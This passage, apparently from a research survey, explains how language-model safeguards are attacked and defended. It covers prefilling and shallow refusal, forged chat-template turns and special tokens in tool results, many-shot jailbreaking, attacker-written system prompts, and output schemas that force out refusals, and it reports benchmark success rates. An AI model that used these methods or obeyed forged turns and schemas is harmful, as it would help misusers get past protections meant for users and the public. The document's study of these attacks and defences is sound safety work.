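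4. As the model reads the opening, it adds whatever refusal signal is missing.
5. While the model writes, it steps in again if the refusal signal falls below its initial level.

Suppose the initial scores are 1.5 for refusal and 2 for harm, and the constant is 3. The target is then 6. If the refusal score has fallen to 0.5 partway through the opening, J-Anchor adds 5.5.

Yang and colleagues tested four models with two kinds of opening. The short opening was the same for every request: a sentence agreeing to help, followed by the start of a numbered list. The long opening was the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer from an abliterated model. The table gives attack success rates on the 313 StrongREJECT requests.

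| Model | Short, no defence | Short, J-Anchor | Long, no defence | Long, J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.2% | 1.0% | 90.4% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 82.7% | 0.0% | 92.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.3% | 0.3% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.7% | 3.8% | 90.7% | 11.5% |

The judge was the HarmBench classifier, which other researchers have found unreliable on borderline replies. But success rates were also low when a DeepSeek model judged the replies, at most 2.5% for short openings and 9.4% for long ones across three sets of requests.

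The side effects were modest but varied by model. On OKTest, a set of harmless requests that sound risky, refusals rose from 22.0% to 23.3% on Llama and from 11.7% to 17.0% on Qwen3.5. Scores on two mathematics tests, as graded by the DeepSeek judge, changed by no more than three points.

To test whether the direction of the correction mattered, the researchers pushed the internal states in random directions instead. With short openings, the attack still succeeded on 34.5% to 49.5% of requests to the Llama and Qwen models. But on Gemma, random directions lowered the rate to 0.3%, so J-Anchor's success on that model is weak evidence about the refusal signal.

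*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) offers another way to use the signal of harm that remains in the model's internal state. Partway through a reply, it inserts the tokens that normally open an assistant turn and reads the internal state there. The signal at these tokens becomes clearer as a harmful reply gets longer, and it is much less clear at ordinary reply tokens. This is compatible with the weakening that Yang and colleagues found, because they measured the signals at the tokens of the forced opening.

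In Yang and colleagues' tests, a version of this defence with a trained detector was about as effective as J-Anchor on Llama and more effective on Qwen3-8B. On Gemma, the measured refusal rate for harmless requests in a test called XSTest depended on the judge. It was 60.4% with one judge and 12.8% with the DeepSeek judge, compared with 15.6% for J-Anchor.

Both defences suit a provider that runs the model for its customers. Anyone running an open-weight model can switch these defences off, but refusal learned in training stays in the weights unless someone edits them or retrains the model.

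### What shallow refusal explains

Shallow refusal directly explains why prefilling works, because the attacker only has to get past the opening of the response. For the same reason, it helps explain why a search for one agreeing token can produce a whole harmful answer, and why sampling the same request many times sometimes works.

The explanation is less complete for optimized suffixes. On HEx-PHI, training on recovery halved GCG's success rate but cut prefilling's by more than 90%. One likely reason is that the suffix stays in the prompt and can still influence the model when it would otherwise start to refuse.

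Results on newer models also suggest that refusal depends on more than the first few tokens. If it depended only on those, any agreeing sentence should work about as well as another. But generic agreement was among the weakest openings that Struppek and colleagues tested, and GPT-OSS usually refused even when they prefilled its reasoning. The original measurements of divergence cover only Llama-2 and Gemma-7B, so they can't show how far into a response refusal extends in current models.

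Some jailbreaks don't force an opening. An attacker may instead disguise a harmful request as fiction or as a harmless technical question, and the model begins to answer because it doesn't treat the request as harmful. Shallow refusal doesn't explain why the model misjudges the request. Deeper refusal could still help if the model recognizes the harm in what it is writing, but J-Anchor would do nothing if the request looked harmless. Shallow refusal also doesn't explain why the altered spelling in Best-of-N can change the model's most likely opening.

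There is little evidence on whether training against one type of attack protects against the other. Gautam and colleagues report that training on jailbreak prompts reduced the effect of prefilling on Gemma-3-27B from 52 to 34 percentage points, which would suggest a partly shared cause. However, their results on transfer are hard to interpret because, for a model trained on a different problem, they describe the same change from 0.49 to 0.87 as a rise in attack success in one place and a rise in refusals in another.

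### Longer and unfamiliar openings

A model trained to reject certain openings may fail to reject others. The tests of the four main defences differ in how far they went beyond what the model had seen in training.

| Defence | Openings used in training | Openings used in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery training (2024) | 1 to 100 tokens of harmful answers | 5 to 40 tokens of harmful answers |
| Consistency training | 23 kinds, for ClearHarm requests | 50 openings, for AdvBench requests |
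| J-Anchor | None | One agreeing sentence, or 500 tokens of a harmful answer |
| INSEP | 86 short agreeing openings | Other agreeing openings, in two layouts |

The 2024 test used openings no longer than those in training, and the success rate still rose from 2.8% to 4.5% as the opening grew. J-Anchor has the best evidence on length, although 11.5% of the long attacks on Qwen3-8B still succeeded. An attacker who already has 500 tokens of a harmful answer has less need of the target model, so such long openings are more a stress test than a likely attack. INSEP's test openings were new to the model but still expressed simple agreement.

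These prefilling tests all used openings fixed in advance, so the attacker could not adapt to the defence by rewriting the ones that failed. This matters because adversarial training protected R2D2 only until researchers changed the template. Struppek and colleagues suggest studying attacks that insert a new opening each time the model starts to refuse. A model trained to switch to refusing once might then have to do so repeatedly.

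## Forged turns and special tokens in the chat template

J-Anchor, described in the previous section, checks for signs of refusal at the token that marks the assistant's role. Role markers are the model's only explicit record of who wrote what. If an attacker forges one, or gets the model to treat ordinary text as one, the model may mistake the attacker's words for a developer's instructions or for its own earlier reply.

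### How the template marks a speaker

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, write a chat that contains one user message as

x = b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂

Here ⊕ joins two pieces of the sequence, b is the special token that opens a turn, e is the one that closes it, r₁ and r₂ name the user and the assistant, and m is the message. Suppose the newspaper's software sends a headline of eight tokens, and b, e, r₁ and r₂ are one token each. The model receives 13 tokens, and only the five from the template mark who is speaking.

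The model learns what the roles mean from its training conversations. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) explains that system messages in training never ask for anything bad, and the model learns to follow them. Assistant messages usually come from the model itself and follow its safety rules, while user messages and tool results can contain anything. A forged system turn therefore carries authority, and a forged assistant turn makes it look as if the model has already agreed.

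### Two ways to forge a turn

Every special token has a written form, which appears in configuration files and logs. If someone types that form into a message, the tokenizer (the software that turns text into tokens) may produce the real special token. The model then receives the same token it would at a genuine boundary between turns. The flaw resembles SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

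If a user types the characters of a special token, a tokenizer can encode them as several ordinary tokens. This keeps the real special token out of the input, but the model may still treat text that looks like a marker as a real one.

In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) compared the two encodings on open-weight models. They put a forged turn inside a tool result and encoded its markers each way, without changing the text. They used the prompt injection benchmark InjecAgent and counted an attack as successful if the model called the tool the attacker had named. The table shows success rates on 400 cases involving harmful tools.

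| Model | Real special tokens | Same text as ordinary tokens | Plain-word labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 75.3% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 26.2% | 31.1% |

Ordinary encoding also makes the prompt slightly longer, but adding the same number of tokens elsewhere changed the success rate by less than two percentage points. The special tokens themselves therefore accounted for most of the attack's success on three of the four models. Qwen3-8B was the exception because it could infer the forged turn from the text. When the researchers suppressed its reasoning, the success rate with ordinary tokens fell to 35.8%.

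The explanation may lie in how a model represents tokens. It converts each one into a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. In chat training, a special token's vector appears only at real turn boundaries, so the model can learn that it marks the start of a new turn. When the researchers replaced the forged markers' vectors in Llama-3.1 with those of the nearest ordinary tokens, the attack still succeeded 98.4% of the time.

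Current closed models also treat forged markers as real. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) placed fake user turns in tool results and compared the model's response with its response when the real user gave it the same malicious task. The tasks came from AgentDojo, another prompt injection benchmark, and the attacker could insert any text because the tool did not filter it.

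| Model | Task from the real user | Task in a forged user turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

For three of these models, a forged user turn was about as effective as a real one. This is serious for software that reads emails or web pages, but it isn't a jailbreak in itself, because the model still refuses what it would refuse from the user. A jailbreaker is already the user, so they gain more from forging the other roles.

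The correct way for a model to tell who sent a passage is to find the latest special token and read the role name after it. Edelman and colleagues argue that models don't reliably learn this rule because cruder ones work almost as well on ordinary training data. A model can guess that a short instruction comes from the user and a block of data from a tool, or it can look for anything that resembles a marker. When the researchers asked models who had sent a passage, misleading content rarely caused errors in Gemini 3.6 Flash, but fake markers often did. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content.

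Forged reasoning can work through style alone, without special tokens or an API that allows prefilling. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes an attack in which another model writes fake reasoning in the target's style, and the attacker puts it in the user's message. One example targets GPT-OSS-20B, whose model family usually refused when Struppek and colleagues prefilled its reasoning with other openings.

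### ChatBug and attacks on hosted services

Developers use conversations that follow the template to train models to refuse, but a caller who controls the raw sequence can omit the template. Jiang and colleagues tested this on 520 AdvBench requests. The table shows the share of replies that Llama Guard 2 classified as harmful.

| Model | Normal template | No markers |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3.7% | 40.4% |
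| Mistral-7B | 22.9% | 55.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 12.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 76.9% |

On Vicuna, 90.6% of the replies without markers contained no stock refusal, so more than half of the apparent successes were probably harmless or useless. Using the wrong template was usually less effective than using none. With OpenAI's ChatML format, for example, the rate on Llama-3 was 0.2%, which suggests that the model's refusals carried over to an unfamiliar format. GPT-3.5 was an exception, with a rate of 77.7% using Vicuna's template.

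Leaving out the markers also strengthened other jailbreaks. GPTFuzzer, which generates variations on handwritten jailbreak prompts, succeeded on 7.3% of requests to Llama-2 with the normal template and 83.3% without it. The study's other main attack, a form of prefilling, worked to some extent on all eight models, which are now old.

Attackers on a chat website control only the text box, so they have to insert special tokens into their own message. *Virtual Context* (2024) did this to make part of a user's message look like the model's output. *MetaBreak* (Zhu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reported that such attacks did worse than expected on hosted services. The website adds its own special tokens around the message, which breaks up the forged conversation, and a safety classifier may block the request.

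Zhu and colleagues adapted the attack by including a few example exchanges that taught the model to ignore the website's markers. They also placed markers inside sensitive words, which disrupted the classifier more than the model. In tests with classifiers, their method beat two established attacks based on prompt wording by 11.6% and 34.8%. They report consistent success on seven online services, including two APIs. Their method can't insert special tokens through the chat websites of closed models because those markers are secret. An API caller doesn't need to know the markers, though, because the API adds them around the caller's messages.

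Hiding which template a model uses offers limited protection if the template is public. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker can test which of several known templates a service uses. Switching to a new template after training can make a model perform worse. When the researchers retrained Gemma-2-2B on another model's template with 10,000 examples, its AlpacaEval 2.0 score fell from 41.2 to 28.8.

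### Invented replies in the message history

An attacker does not need to forge markers when the API accepts invented assistant turns, because the server adds genuine markers to them. One of Meng and colleagues' attacks adapts prefilling to this setting. The caller invents an earlier reply that agrees to the request, then asks the model to continue it. Another attack gives the model a word-substitution task that disguises the request and delays the harmful part of the answer. Allowing ten queries per request, Meng and colleagues report success rates of 89% on Llama-3.1-8B and 82% on GPT-4o with AdvBench requests. These rates are much higher than a single invented turn could be expected to achieve, because the attack also rewrites the prompt between queries.

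Editing a real conversation can also help an attack succeed. *GRAF* (2025) argues that refusals and safety warnings in the history make later refusals more likely. Its attack therefore discards exchanges in which the model refused and uses another model to remove warnings from the remaining answers. The target then receives a history in which it has always complied without hesitation.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

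An attacker can invent hundreds of exchanges instead of one. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues filled long prompts with invented dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then added the real request at the end. On Claude 2.0, five such exchanges had no effect, but 256 worked consistently. In another test, about 128 were enough to make all five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, give malicious answers to questions about personality.

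The attack uses in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. The same ability lets the headline sorter learn from the one correct answer that its developer supplies. Anil and colleagues found that the attack's strength follows a power law:

−E[log P(harmful reply)] = C·n^(−α) + K

Here E is an average over requests, n is the number of invented exchanges, and C, α and K are constants fitted to the results. Suppose someone gives the newspaper's chatbot a history in which it writes poems, and that C is 8, α is 0.5 and K is 0. With four invented exchanges, the average log probability of another poem is −4, which corresponds to a probability of about 2%. The probability rises to 37% with 64 exchanges and 61% with 256.

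Performance on harmless tasks followed similar power laws, so weakening the attack may also make the model worse at learning from examples. Larger versions of Claude 2.0 learned from fewer examples, which made them easier to attack. The examples didn't have to match the final request, as long as they covered a wide enough range of subjects.

Anil and colleagues then trained models to respond safely to prompts with up to ten invented exchanges. This increased C but hardly changed α. In the poetry example, an attacker could offset a doubling of C by using four times as many exchanges. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) says that such training merely delayed the jailbreak. Adding warnings before and after the prompt worked much better, reducing the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one test with 205 exchanges. However, the researchers had not measured how the warnings affected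 legitimate requests.

Ackerman and Panickssery, one of whom also worked on the original study, got a better result from training Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples, including attacks with up to 65 exchanges. The training greatly flattened the power law and almost eliminated successful attacks at 48 exchanges, the most they tested. The model also refused fewer harmless requests than before and could still learn harmless tasks from examples.

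The longer training examples may explain the difference between the two studies. However, the newer study tested no attacks longer than those in training, so its result may not hold for longer ones. For one set of harmful requests, the researchers projected that attacks would start to work again at about 256 exchanges, or 32,000 tokens. That length exceeds the 8,192-token limit in their experiments but is well within the limits of many current models.

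Long prompts may also weaken refusal for other reasons. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) reports that prompts full of harmful examples could fail, while harmless questions and answers, or even meaningless filler text, still exposed weaknesses. A filter that counts harmful examples would miss prompts filled with harmless or meaningless text.

### Repairs and their costs

The easiest fix is to encode everything from users and tools as ordinary tokens. This preserves the text and added only 7 to 33 tokens per forged turn in Zhan and colleagues' tests. Deleting the special-token markers is cruder because it would remove part of a programmer's question about chat templates.

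The standard option in Hugging Face's tokenizers covers only tokens that the model's configuration declares special. Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face and found 67 distinct configurations. In 33 of these, used by 255 of the models, the option missed tokens that mark tool calls and results. Fixing this requires checking every token with a structural role.

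Encoding also fails against an attacker who looks for substitutes for the markers. On Llama-3.1, Zhan and colleagues tried over 100 alternative spellings, and the best raised the attack's success rate to 92.2%, compared with 98.0% without the defence. On three of the four models, the best substitute for each marker was an ordinary token with a similar vector. Zhu and colleagues had earlier used the same weakness to get around filters that remove special tokens.

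Building the template on the provider's server prevents callers from omitting or rearranging markers. Jiang and colleagues couldn't run their attack that omits markers on Gemini or Claude because those APIs offered no way to change the format. Developers lose some flexibility, since they can no longer write the raw sequence themselves. Applications can undo the protection. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) examines software that combines several roles into one user message before sending it, which gives the developer's instructions no more authority than text an attacker inserts.

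A more fundamental change would carry role information outside the text. Edelman and colleagues list proposals that add a role signal to every token's vector, leave gaps in the position numbers between messages, or process each role in a separate stream. These proposals require changing the model and doing new training. Their developers report better resistance to prompt injection but did not test forged special tokens.

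Training on broken templates works with existing designs but can make the model less useful. Jiang and colleagues trained Vicuna on both of their attacks for 20 passes through the data. The success rate of the attack without markers fell from 40.4% to zero, and that of the prefilling attack fell from about 89% to at most 6.4%. The model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, dropped from 6.28 to 6.02. A defence that changed how the model chose tokens lowered the score further, to 5.93, and did not stop either attack.

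Such training may also protect only against the forgeries it includes. Edelman and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to identify the true sender despite misleading content, but it still failed on fake markers in Qwen's own format. Training on fake markers gave no protection against misleading content.

A proposed detector reads the model's internal state at each token and estimates which role the model has assigned to that token. The server knows the true role, so a mismatch reveals a forgery. The detector separated forged from clean tool results almost perfectly and needed little extra computation. Only a provider with access to the model's internal state can use it, and it misses prompt injections that don't imitate another role.

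Neither the detector nor safer encoding works against invented assistant turns in an API request. The server labels those turns as the assistant's, so the markers are real and the roles match. To catch them, a provider would have to check whether the model wrote the replies.

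## System prompts written by the attacker

An attacker with an API key can write the system prompt directly, so they don't need to forge a developer's instructions. Providers train models to give the system prompt more weight than a user's message because a business normally writes it, but the model can't check whether the account belongs to a business or an attacker.

### The order of trust

The *Model Spec* is a public document in which OpenAI (2025) describes how its models should behave. It gives every instruction a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones. The October 2025 edition has these levels:

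| Level | Source of the instruction |
|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec's fixed rules, which no message can change |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or messages it adds |
| Developer | The API customer, or defaults that only a developer can change |
| User | The person using the application, or defaults that a user can change |
| Guideline | Defaults that give way even to an implied preference |
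| No authority | The model's earlier replies, tool results and quoted text |

OpenAI uses "system" for its own messages, which it may add to a conversation without telling the developer. A developer's system prompt belongs to the developer level.

One reason to give developers this much control is that they know things the model doesn't. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) notes that a model sees only the current conversation and rarely knows the user's situation or what other safeguards exist. The newspaper knows who reads it and what its chatbot is for. Developers are also bound by the provider's usage policies and can lose their accounts if they break them.

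The Model Spec gives a different reason. OpenAI trusts that developers who impose overly strict rules on their users will lose out to competitors. Competition may protect users from an unreasonable business, but it is no reason to trust an attacker, who has no customers.

The Spec also acknowledges that a model behind an API cannot determine whether there is an end user separate from the developer. It treats developer and user messages alike unless a conversation contains both, so a forbidden request should be no more likely to succeed in one than in the other. In practice, writing the system prompt helps an attacker, who can then change defaults that only developers may change and describe a made-up application with a respectable purpose and expert users, which the model cannot verify.

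### How a model learns to rank instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that many attacks succeed because models give a developer's instructions no more priority than text from users or websites. They compared this to a computer that runs every program with full control of the machine. They proposed training the model to give the developer's system message the highest priority, followed by the user's messages, the model's own outputs and, last, tool results.

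A lower-ranked instruction is "aligned" if it fits the higher-ranked ones. If the newspaper's chatbot has instructions to discuss the news, a reader's request for answers in Spanish is aligned, and the model should follow it. A request that the chatbot act as a gardening assistant is "misaligned". The model should ignore misaligned instructions where it can and refuse if it cannot proceed otherwise.

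The OpenAI researchers built different training data for each case. For aligned instructions, they had a model write requests with several parts, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish. They placed the parts of each request at different levels and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had been in the system message.

For misaligned instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen them. If s is the system message, u is the legitimate input and a is the conflicting instruction, the method can be written as minimizing

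−log p(y* | s, u, a), where y* is an answer to s and u alone

If someone inserts an order to write a greeting into a headline, the correct training answer, y*, is still the headline's section. For tasks like this, in which nothing in the input should count as an instruction, the researchers produced y* by temporarily adding a warning to treat the input as data. They discarded examples in which GPT-4 judged that the attack had worked despite the warning, then trained the model without it.

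They also used reinforcement learning to train a second model to write instructions that would mislead the first. They inserted the instructions into search results and trained the first model to give its original answer.

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, on hierarchy examples and compared it with a copy that had similar training without them. Robustness improved on all the main tests, by up to 63%. It also improved by up to 34% on types of attack left out of training, such as attempts to extract a password from the system message. Describing the hierarchy in the system message instead worked much less well.

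Scores on general capability tests were comparable, but the trained model did worse on two sets of harmless requests, one made up of basic questions about the system message and the other of requests written to look like jailbreaks.

### Why the ranking does not stop a hostile developer

In the formula above, training protects s from a. This helps a business that puts its instructions in s when an attack comes from a user or a web page. If the attacker writes s, the attack is in the part of the prompt that the model was trained to follow, and no higher-ranked message overrules it.

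In ordinary training conversations, the model almost always follows its system prompt, which strengthens its habit of doing so. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) is mainly about text that wrongly receives a privileged label, but a hostile developer's text receives the same label legitimately.

A hierarchy needs a level above developers to restrain them, and the 2024 version had none. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes five levels, specifies that lower levels must not override platform safety, and accounts for the severity of violations during training. Five levels create ten pairs that can conflict, compared with three pairs for three levels, but only the pairs that place the developer below another source help against a hostile developer.

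Resisting prompt injection by third parties is also a separate ability from refusing harmful requests by customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model was better than Opus 4.7 at refusing malicious requests in agent tasks but somewhat more vulnerable to prompt injection, a gap that Anthropic's additional safeguards closed in practice. A good score on prompt injection is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse a harmful system prompt.

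### Measuring the effect of a harmful system prompt

Wallace and colleagues came close to simulating a hostile developer in their jailbreak tests by putting the jailbreak text in the system message. They paired known jailbreaks with unsafe requests and had GPT-4 judge whether the model refused. They report that robustness to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, although the hierarchy training included none.

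Ranking alone can't explain this improvement, since the jailbreak text had the highest rank. The model may have learned to distrust text that looks like an attack, wherever it appears. That would fit its poorer performance on harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks. If so, the training would protect less well against a harmful system prompt that reads like an ordinary business's instructions.

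To measure how much the system role itself contributes, a tester has to send the same text once in the system prompt and once in the user's message. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model complies with 2% of harmful requests sent alone, 10% when the user's message adds a false explanation, and 25% when the same explanation is in the system prompt. The explanation adds 8 percentage points, and moving it to the system prompt adds another 15. Wallace and colleagues' jailbreak tests put the text only in the system prompt, so they can't separate the two effects.

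Even with the same judge and number of attempts, moving the attack text between the system prompt and the user message changes both its role and its distance from the reply. A control with harmless text of equal length in the other position would at least keep the prompt length constant.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 includes an automated behavioural audit that covers cooperation with misuse. Anthropic found the model better than Opus 4.7 on most measures of alignment and generally at least as good at handling harmful requests. These findings combine many situations, so they don't show how much a hostile system prompt increases compliance.

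*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents OpenAI's test suite for the Model Spec, which tries to cover as many of the Spec's rules as possible with a small number of examples. OpenAI reports that newer models follow the Spec better, though a small part of the improvement comes from holding older models to newer rules. Like other tests with few attempts, the suite provides little evidence about an attacker who keeps rewriting the system prompt until one version works.

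### System messages in the middle of a conversation

Until May 2026, the developer's instructions to Claude went in a single field before the conversation. That month, Anthropic began letting developers using Opus 4.8 add system messages after a user's turn, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). By July, the feature was also available on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

Mid-conversation system messages let a developer change instructions during a long session without making the server process the earlier text again. The newspaper's chatbot might start with instructions for all readers and receive new ones when a reader logs in as a subscriber. These messages can also make an application safer, because the developer can send updates in a role the user doesn't control instead of in a user message, which a user could imitate.

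Anthropic has since extended the feature, with two additions in beta:

- In September 2026, it introduced system messages that apply only until the next user message. They stay in the history, but the model no longer reads them on later turns.
- Later that month, developers became able to define new tools inside a mid-conversation system message.

These features let a hostile developer use the privileged channel more flexibly. An attacker could already rewrite the original system prompt and resend the conversation, and can now also place new instructions directly after a refusal, close to where the model starts its next reply. If an instruction applies for only one turn, the model's later context may contain its compliant answer without the instruction that led to it, much as it would contain a reply the attacker had invented. How much either change would help an attack is uncertain. The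 temporary instruction remains in the history, so a safety system that reads the full request could still find it.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, returns an error if a caller changes the system prompt, tools or earlier messages and then sends back reasoning that the model wrote after the changed part. The check applies to every account that uses the model. It prevents callers from attaching the model's real reasoning to an altered history, but they can avoid the error by leaving that reasoning out of the request.

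### Rules that no developer can change

The Model Spec's root rules are its main defense against a hostile developer. They apply no matter who writes the system prompt, and they mostly forbid the model to contribute to catastrophic risks, cause direct physical harm, break the law or undermine the chain of command. If two root rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing. OpenAI also lists uses it prohibits in every deployment, including terrorism, child abuse, mass surveillance and the creation of biological, nuclear and cyber weapons.

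In one of the Spec's examples of the limits, a developer says that a library assistant may print any book in full, but the model should still decline to reproduce a protected text. In another, a system message describes a special testing mode and instructs the model to ignore its safety policies. The model should still refuse the forbidden request that follows, even though a system message ranks above anything a developer can write.

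Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects OpenAI's announcements, describes a later revision, in October 2026, that reorganized the Spec around five values, including harm minimization and faithfulness to human intent. The announcement mentions changes to some defaults and the removal of most detailed style guidance, but no change to what developers can unlock.

Anthropic's counterpart is a constitution that sets out the values it wants Claude to have. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.8 adheres to it well overall, but that doesn't guarantee that the model will stay within each limit under attack.

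A published rule protects people only if training makes the model follow it. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, partly because training can't cover every situation and a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. A hostile system prompt can exploit these gaps by making a forbidden request look like something else.

Fixed rules also restrict legitimate developers, who can't switch them off even for a good purpose. OpenAI acknowledges that models without such restrictions can be very useful for safety testing, but says its public models should still follow the rules. It tries to limit the problem by letting developers or users change most of its guidance.

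### Screening requests and acting against accounts

A safety classifier can be built without the main model's deference to developers. It can apply the same standard to a harmful instruction in the system prompt and in a user message, or judge the reply regardless of who asked for it. This makes it a useful second check when the main model follows a false but convincing system prompt.

Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with classifiers that check requests, and also check replies as the model writes them. The release notes have no information on whether the classifiers treat text from developers and users differently. When a classifier blocks a request, the API returns a refusal, and the developer can have another model try the request.

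These classifiers also block legitimate customers by mistake. In June, Anthropic stopped charging for refusals that arrive before the model has written anything. In September, it resumed charging for three categories, including biology, because it measured few false positives there. Cybersecurity is not among the three, so it may produce more false positives, though the notes give no error rates.

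Screening can also conflict with confidentiality. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for its Fable models, and customers need its express permission to use the newest ones without retention. A newspaper that handles material from anonymous sources might have to use another model.

Providers can also act against the customer. OpenAI automatically monitors for breaches of its usage policies and, after human review, may refer cases to the police if they involve an imminent threat of serious physical harm. Providers check who the customer is before granting access to some sensitive capabilities, as Anthropic does for Claude Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI does for the security tools in its *Changelog* (2026).

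Enforcement is harder when the account belongs to a company that resells access or runs a platform for other developers. One malicious customer could lead the provider to restrict the whole company. In October 2026, Anthropic introduced user profiles, which let such a company identify the customer each request is for. Anthropic can then restrict or ban that customer alone, and the company can see when this happens.

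The company has to add this information to its requests and keep track of restrictions. The system also relies on the company to identify its customers honestly. The system should help a legitimate platform remove an attacker, but a hostile developer could invent several customers and divide the requests among them. The provider would still need to look for patterns across the whole account.

An attacker with a stolen API key can send requests as an established business, and if the provider responds by suspending the account, the business loses its service. Anthropic now lets customers set expiry dates for keys. A beta feature introduced in November 2026 also lets them list the internet addresses from which covered services will accept requests. These controls limit how long or where a stolen key works, but an address list may be hard to maintain for a developer whose software runs from changing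 addresses.

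## Output formats that leave no room for a refusal

A hostile system prompt is only text that the model can decline to follow, but the provider's software enforces an output schema at every token. The newspaper uses a schema so that its headline sorter always returns an object with a section in it. The software prevents the model from writing anything that doesn't fit the schema, so it can also block a refusal.

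### How constrained decoding works

In constrained decoding, software forbids every token that would break a required format. The technique needs no change to the model or the prompt, according to *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026). It has five steps:

1. The software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid reply.
2. Before each token, it finds the tokens that could still lead to a valid reply.
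3. It sets the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity, which gives them a probability of zero.
4. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 100%, then picks a token.
5. It updates its position in the grammar and returns to step 2.

If A is the set of permitted tokens, the new probability of a permitted token v is

P′(v) = P(v) / Σ P(u)

where the sum runs over every token u in A. Checking a whole vocabulary before each token would be slow, so some software prepares a list of permitted tokens for each position in the grammar. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that each step then needs only a table lookup.

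Suppose someone asks the newspaper's chatbot for a limerick and sets a schema that requires an object with one entry, "limerick". With invented numbers, the first token comes out like this:

| Token | Normal probability | Permitted? | Probability with the schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 95% | No | 0% |
| Sure | 3% | No | 0% |
| { | 2% | Yes | 100% |

The output must start with an opening bracket instead of a refusal because nothing else can begin a valid object. The grammar then forces the entry's name, a colon and a quotation mark. The chatbot can still write an apology in the entry if the schema allows any text there, but this may be impossible if the schema allows only certain values or patterns.

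The same thing happens in harmless applications. A headline about a cake recipe fits none of the newspaper's four sections, but the sorter has to choose one. OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, a guide for developers, warns that a model may invent content when the input is unrelated to the schema. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) distinguishes a reply's valid structure from its correct meaning.

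### How a schema differs from prefilling

Forcing the first few characters of the limerick object has the same effect as prefilling them. A schema can also allow only one value for an entry, which makes the model write text the caller chose, such as a sentence agreeing to the request.

But prefilling controls only the start of a reply, while a schema applies at every position. It can alternate fixed text with passages the model writes freely. It can also keep the model from stopping early, because the end-of-turn token is blocked until the object is complete. This could make the training described earlier, which teaches a model to switch to a refusal partway through a harmful answer, less effective, because the model can switch only where the format has room for a refusal.

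A schema also puts the instruction in a separate field of the request, so a safety classifier that checks only the messages will miss it.

In a case study in *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked at how the format changes the next token from Phi-3.5-MoE, an open Microsoft model. An agreeing opening alone barely reduced the probability of a refusal, but requiring a data object cut it by about half. When the schema also contained the harmful request as fixed text, direct refusals disappeared, though harmless answers remained likely.

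### Requests hidden in the schema

Zhang and colleagues tested two attacks on 13 models, using GPT-4o as the judge. The simpler attack pairs a harmless prompt with a schema whose fixed text contains the harmful request and the start of a reply agreeing to it. The schema forces the model to write both, and the model then continues with an answer.

The researchers first screened only the prompts, with the detector JBShield. The schema attack succeeded on 95.8% to 100% of AdvBench requests across nine models, and the detector made no difference. On Llama-3.1-8B, JBShield reduced the success rates of five established prompt attacks to below 1%. When the researchers moved those attacks into the schema, the detector did not change their success rates. This was predictable because JBShield did not check the schema, but it shows that a provider screening only prompts would miss such attacks.

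Screening the schema with the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 cut the average success rate of these attacks from 95.8% to 7.9% across three commercial models and five benchmarks.

The second attack divides the request between the prompt and the schema. Neither part looks harmful alone, and the model has to combine them. The table shows results for GPT-4o on AdvBench.

| Attack | No schema screening | Schema screened | Prompt and schema screened together |
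|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.2% | 1.2% | – |
| Request in the schema | 100% | 3.4% | – |
| Request divided between the two | 99.8% | 98.1% | 75.8% |

For the last column, the researchers had GPT-4o read both parts, and it caught 24.2% of the attacks. Llama Guard caught 28.6%, which would leave a success rate of about 71%.

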